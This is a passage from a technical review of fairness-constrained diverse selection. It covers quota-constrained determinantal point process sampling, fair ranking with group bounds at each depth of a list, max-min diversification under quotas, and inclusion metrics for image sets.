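The loss under equal race quotas may have been small because the smaller group had many members. Only 14.3 percent of the records were labelled non-Caucasian, but that is about 715 people from whom to choose 200. In the most unbalanced image experiment, the sampler had to take 20 pictures of men from about 44. The result fits the authors' earlier expectation that quotas would cause less loss when the smaller group has more members, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for this to be a direct test.

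The k-DPP itself somewhat overrepresented the smaller groups relative to the data. Its average fairness scores correspond to about 38 percent women, compared with 32 percent in the data, and 18 percent non-Caucasian, compared with 14 percent. Race was one of the recorded fields, so the features probably carried some information about the groups, unlike the SIFT features in the image experiments. All the DPP figures come from the Sample and Project algorithm, whose output only approximates the distributions it is meant to follow.

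### Markov chains with a guarantee

*Fractionally Log-Concave and Sector-Stable Polynomials* (Alimohammadi, Anari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a Markov chain can sample from a P-DPP in polynomial time when the number of groups is constant. The paper analyses chains that change several items at once. Each step removes a few random items, then chooses among all valid ways to refill the set with probability proportional to squared volume. In the illustration where the 2016 chain gets stuck, the new chain can remove both items and move directly from a1, b2 to a2, b1.

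The number of items to remove depends on the number of groups but not on the size of the sample or the dataset. This matters because the number of possible refills grows quickly with each item removed. Removing two items from a sample of a few dozen, drawn from 800 pictures, already leaves around 300,000 possible replacement pairs before the quotas are applied.

The proof replaces negative dependence with a weaker property. Under quotas, including one item can make another more likely to be included, but Alimohammadi and colleagues showed that one item's total effect on the probabilities of all the others stays below a constant. Strong positive correlations are therefore limited to small groups of items, and a chain that can exchange a few items at once can still move between subsets despite them.

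Polynomial-time sampling for a constant number of groups was already possible using the polynomial's coefficients. The new chain requires only the relative probabilities of individual sets, so it also works for related distributions whose polynomials are too hard to evaluate. The single-swap chain used in 2016 can still get stuck.

Anari, Dereziński and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Sparsification of Discrete Distributions using Entropic Independence*, gave the running time as roughly (mk)^(1/α), where α is a constant for any fixed number of groups. For 800 pictures and a sample of 40, an exponent 1/α of 2 would mean about a billion operations, and an exponent of 4 about 10^18. The researchers also made repeated sampling faster. After estimating once how likely each item is to be selected, the algorithm can draw each new sample from a much smaller, randomly chosen part of the dataset, provided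 k is small compared with m.

Using many processors speeds up sampling further. The exact sampler picks its k items in sequence, because each choice affects the next. Anari, Burgess and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Speedups in Parallel Sampling from Determinantal Distributions*, drew the items in batches of nearly √k, ignoring their effects on one another, and then accepted or rejected each batch to correct the probabilities. A batch of that size rarely contains two strongly linked items, so rejections stay manageable. For a constant number of groups, this reduces the parallel running time from about k rounds to little more than √k, but requires a very large, though polynomial, number of processors. The method computes its probabilities by interpolating polynomials, as the exact samplers of 2016 and 2017 did.

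The guarantees for these chains and for the parallel method treat the number of groups as a constant. Someone with quotas for forty combinations of gender, race and age would still need something like Sample and Project. Its running time does not depend on the number of groups, but its error bound gets worse as groups are added.

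## From sampling to ranking, and how others used the paper, 2017 to 2026

A P-DPP returns a set of items in no particular order. A search page that shows 20 men and then 20 women meets an equal quota, but someone who looks only at the first ten results sees no women. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) dealt with ordered lists by limiting how many items from each group can appear in the top one, top two, top three and so on.

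### Limits at every depth of the list

The ranking problem has m items and n positions to fill. W_ij is the value of putting item i in position j, and the value of a ranking is the sum of these values over its positions. A common choice for W_ij is the item's quality multiplied by a weight that shrinks further down the list, so that mistakes near the top lower the total value the most. With this choice and no other conditions, sorting the items by quality gives the best ranking.

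The user then sets a lower bound L_kℓ and an upper bound U_kℓ for every group ℓ and every k from 1 to n. The first k items must include at least L_kℓ and at most U_kℓ from group ℓ. The task is to find the highest-value ranking that meets all the bounds.

In a small invented example, three men have quality scores of 10, 9 and 8, and two women have scores of 7 and 5. The four positions have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The same bounds apply to both genders.

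| Position (weight) | No bounds | At most 2 of the top 3 | At most 1 of the top 2 and 2 of the top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | Man, 10 | Man, 10 | Man, 10 |
| 2 (3) | Man, 9 | Man, 9 | Woman, 7 |
| 3 (2) | Man, 8 | Woman, 7 | Man, 9 |
| 4 (1) | Woman, 7 | Man, 8 | Woman, 5 |
| Total value | 90 | 89 | 84 |

The first two rankings contain the same four people. A quota of three men and one woman for the whole list would have left the woman in last place, while the bound on the top three moves her up and lowers the total score by one point. The stricter bounds lower it by six points, partly because they replace the third man with a lower-scoring woman.

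### Easy and hard cases

If every item belongs to exactly one group and there are only upper bounds, a greedy algorithm finds the best ranking. It fills the positions from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring item that doesn't break a bound. With p groups this takes O(np + m) time, and it produces all three rankings in the table. The proof requires that a better item gains at least as much from a higher position as a worse one does. In the example, the two best men contribute 67 points if the better one is ranked higher and 66 if the order is reversed. If there are also lower bounds, a network flow algorithm solves the problem in roughly n²m steps.

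Overlapping groups make the problem harder. Suppose there are two positions, and the list may contain at most one woman and at most one person over 60. If the best candidate is a woman of 65, the greedy algorithm picks her first and reaches both limits. It then has to reject a younger woman and a man over 60, who together would have filled the list.

When items can have three or more attributes, even deciding whether any ranking meets the upper bounds is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is very unlikely to exist. Celis and her co-authors proved this by recasting a matching problem as a ranking problem. The matching problem is to choose n groups of three from a given list so that no member appears twice. Each group becomes an item, and each member becomes an attribute with an upper bound of one. A valid ranking then exists exactly when the matching problem has a solution. They left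 the case of two attributes open.

They also gave a linear-time approximation algorithm that avoids this obstacle by assuming that, for each position, there are at least n items whose attributes all have upper bounds that rise at that position. The algorithm finds a ranking worth at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best one, where Δ is the largest number of attributes any item has. The ranking exceeds each upper bound by at most a factor of two.

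For three attributes, this guarantees only a fifth of the best value. The factor of two can also make a bound useless, as when a limit of 5 men in the top 10 becomes a limit of 10. Celis and colleagues acknowledged this problem but expected better results in practice, because the worst cases arise only when valuable items have many attributes. They reported no experiments to test this.

### What the ranking model shares with the P-DPP

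In both the 2016 and 2017 papers, the user chooses the fairness constraints and the original objective stays the same. In the ranking paper, Celis and colleagues explained that they did not simply adjust the values to favour diversity because this might not stop a group with much higher values than the rest from dominating the list.

The ranking model is more flexible about groups, since it allows ranges and overlapping attributes. But it has no equivalent of geometric diversity, because the value of a ranking is a sum over separate items. Two nearly identical pictures can appear next to each other and both count in full. The authors suggested studying objectives in which an item's value depends on the items ranked above it.

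The ranking algorithms also search for one best list, while a P-DPP draws a subset at random. Someone who narrowly misses the best list is therefore left out every time the algorithm runs. For future work, Celis and colleagues proposed sampling rankings in proportion to their value, which would be the closest counterpart to a P-DPP.

Both methods can treat similar individuals differently because of their groups. In the most unbalanced 2016 experiment, the quotas required selecting 20 of about 44 pictures of men and 20 of 400 pictures of women. On average, a picture of a man had a 45 percent chance of selection, compared with 5 percent for a picture of a woman. In the ranking paper, Celis and colleagues accepted this kind of trade-off for web pages but wrote that ranking people may need further thought.

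The 2018 revision of the ranking paper cites the workshop paper twice. The first citation is in a discussion of related work on choosing varied subsets, which the authors call "considerably different" because it needs no ranking. The second is in a list of algorithms that counter bias. Neither citation credits the workshop paper as the source of the ranking model, although Celis and Vishnoi co-wrote both papers.

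In 2018 Celis, Lingxiao Huang and Vishnoi applied the same approach to elections that choose several winners, such as a committee. The voters' preferences determine a score for each possible committee, and the user limits how many members can come from each group. The score is submodular, meaning that a candidate adds less to a larger committee, so it can account for redundancy between candidates, which the ranking model leaves out. For groups that don't overlap, their algorithm guarantees about 63 percent of the best possible score.

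### The version that others cite

The April 2017 paper on the complexity of constrained sampling cites the workshop paper as an application of its methods to fairness. The February 2018 preprint of the longer paper calls the workshop paper a "short version" of itself. Of five works by other researchers between 2020 and 2026, four cite the longer paper. The fifth, *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020), cites the workshop paper and the ranking paper instead.

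*Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) reused the paper most directly. It covers data that arrives one item at a time and is too large to store. The algorithm builds a good selection as items arrive and keeps a few spare items from each group, which it uses at the end to fill any group that has too few.

In one experiment, El Halabi and colleagues followed the 2018 setup for the Adult records and linked to its authors' code. They searched for a set with a large determinant instead of sampling one, and kept five racial groups close to their shares of the data. An algorithm with upper bounds but no lower bounds missed the targets by about 100 places in a selection of 600, so limiting the larger groups did not ensure enough members of the smaller ones.

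They reported that fair selections scored within 15 percent of unconstrained ones in all their experiments. This figure means little for the Adult records, because they added a large constant to the logarithm of the determinant to keep it positive. The plotted scores, including those of random selections, all lie within 1 percent of one another.

### Distances instead of volumes

Other researchers kept the quotas but replaced the determinant. In *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020) used max-min diversification, which looks for the set whose two closest items are as far apart as possible. Their version requires exactly k_i items from each group i, as a P-DPP does. They noted that the 2018 paper models fairness the same way but measures diversity differently.

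The two measures can rank sets of three or more items differently. Three arrows of length one that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have tips 1.73 apart, but they span zero volume. Three arrows of length one at right angles to each other have tips only 1.41 apart, but they span the largest possible volume. The first set scores higher on max-min, and the second scores higher on the determinant.

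Max-min works better than the determinant when the data has few dimensions. Moumoulidou and colleagues used the example of choosing four Nobel laureates of different ages. If age is the only feature, any set of two or more people has zero volume, but the gaps between their ages are still informative. Adding products of features, as Celis and colleagues did with the Adult records, avoids this problem but changes what the determinant measures.

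The measure also affects how much diversity the quotas seem to cost. Mahabadi and Trajanovski (2023), in *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization*, selected Reddit messages from four time periods, with quotas that were either equal or larger for recent messages. They compared the results with selections made without quotas:

| Measure of diversity | Loss under quotas |
|---|---|
| Sum of all pairwise distances | 0.1 to 1.2 percent |
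| Sum of each item's distance to its nearest neighbour | 2 to 19 percent |
| Smallest distance between any two items | 44 to 52 percent |

A selection of 20 messages has 190 pairs, so a few close pairs barely affect the sum of all distances, but a single close pair determines the smallest distance. Mahabadi and Trajanovski attributed the large loss to this sensitivity. Some of the loss may also come from the algorithms, since the max-min methods with quotas had weaker guarantees than those without. The small losses in the P-DPP experiments therefore do not show that quotas reduce diversity only slightly under other measures.

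Researchers have since improved the guarantees for max-min. With ten groups, the general algorithm from 2020 guarantees a smallest distance of at least 1/29 of the best possible, and an algorithm from 2022 raised this to 1/11. In *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search*, Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee of 1/4 for any fixed number of groups. For two groups they reached 1/2, and no fast algorithm can do better unless P = NP.

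Their method first selects varied items within each group separately, much like the k_i-DPP, so the set can contain similar items from different groups. It then repairs these conflicts by swapping several items at once while preserving the quotas. Each repair reduces the number of items that are too close to another, so at most k repairs are needed.

Ansari and colleagues credit Moumoulidou and colleagues with the first study of "fair diversity maximization". This is consistent with how Ansari and colleagues define the term, which covers only max-min diversity with group quotas. They list the 2018 paper separately, among studies of other selection objectives. Moumoulidou and colleagues claimed only to be the first to add fairness constraints to max-min diversity.

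Celis and colleagues described their 2016 work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first systematic study of both kinds of diversity together. That claim needs qualifying, because optimisation research had already combined quotas with diversity. Mahabadi and Trajanovski cite a 2013 paper by Abbassi, Mirrokni and Thakur on the sum of distances under quotas, and a 2016 conference paper by Nikolov and Singh on maximising determinants under them. The workshop paper's contribution was to connect quotas for sensitive attributes with sampling for variety.

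### What counting people misses

Mitchell and colleagues argued that researchers had often confused different meanings of diversity. They used "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind, including geometric measures such as the determinant. They reserved "diversity" for the representation of groups that differ in social power, and "inclusion" for how well a selection represents a particular person. In these terms, a P-DPP makes heterogeneous subsets more likely and can enforce a form of diversity through its quotas, but it does not measure inclusion.

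Their example is a set of pictures for "construction worker" that includes several genders and skin colours. The men appear in realistic, modern work situations, while the women and people of other genders look passive or appear as historical nostalgia, toys or clip art. The set could meet a gender quota and still reinforce the idea that construction is men's work. This is a strong objection to treating correct proportions as sufficient, and it fits the portrayal problems that Kay and colleagues had found in real search results.

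Mitchell and colleagues proposed scoring each picture from −1 to 1 for how well it represents a given person, with negative scores for stereotypes. In one example, a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin searches for "scientist" and can see two of three pictures. All three show women, so their scores depend on skin tone and age. The first and third pictures have the highest average score. The first and second have the highest minimum score, because the third matches her skin tone poorly. An equal gender quota would reject every pair, even though she might feel well represented by them.

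They tested these ideas in an online survey with 491 valid responses. People compared sets of pictures for eight occupations, designed to be diverse, inclusive, both or neither. On both questions, people most often chose the sets designed to be both. They rated the sets designed to be only inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, as intended, but they rated the sets designed to be only diverse the same way, so the survey only partly supports the distinction. It also tested sets chosen by hand, rather than an algorithm that uses the scores.

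Inclusion scores are harder to apply than quotas because they require information about the viewer and a judgement about each picture. The simple formulas in the scientist example compare only gender, skin tone and age, so they would not detect that a toy construction worker is a poor portrayal. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that their score could miss stereotypes of people other than the viewer.

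Quotas can still guarantee that a group appears at all, and anyone with accurate labels can check whether a selection meets them. Quotas can also cover combinations of attributes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Black woman who receives film recommendations split between films starring Black men and films starring white women. Separate quotas for race and gender would allow this, but a quota for films starring Black women would prevent it.

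The two approaches can be combined, and Mitchell and colleagues intended their measures to be usable alongside fairness constraints. In the ranking model, for example, a designer could give stereotyped pictures a lower W_ij. The bounds would determine how many women appear near the top, and the W_ij values would favour pictures of women doing the job. This would work only if the pool contained enough such pictures and someone had judged the pictures well.
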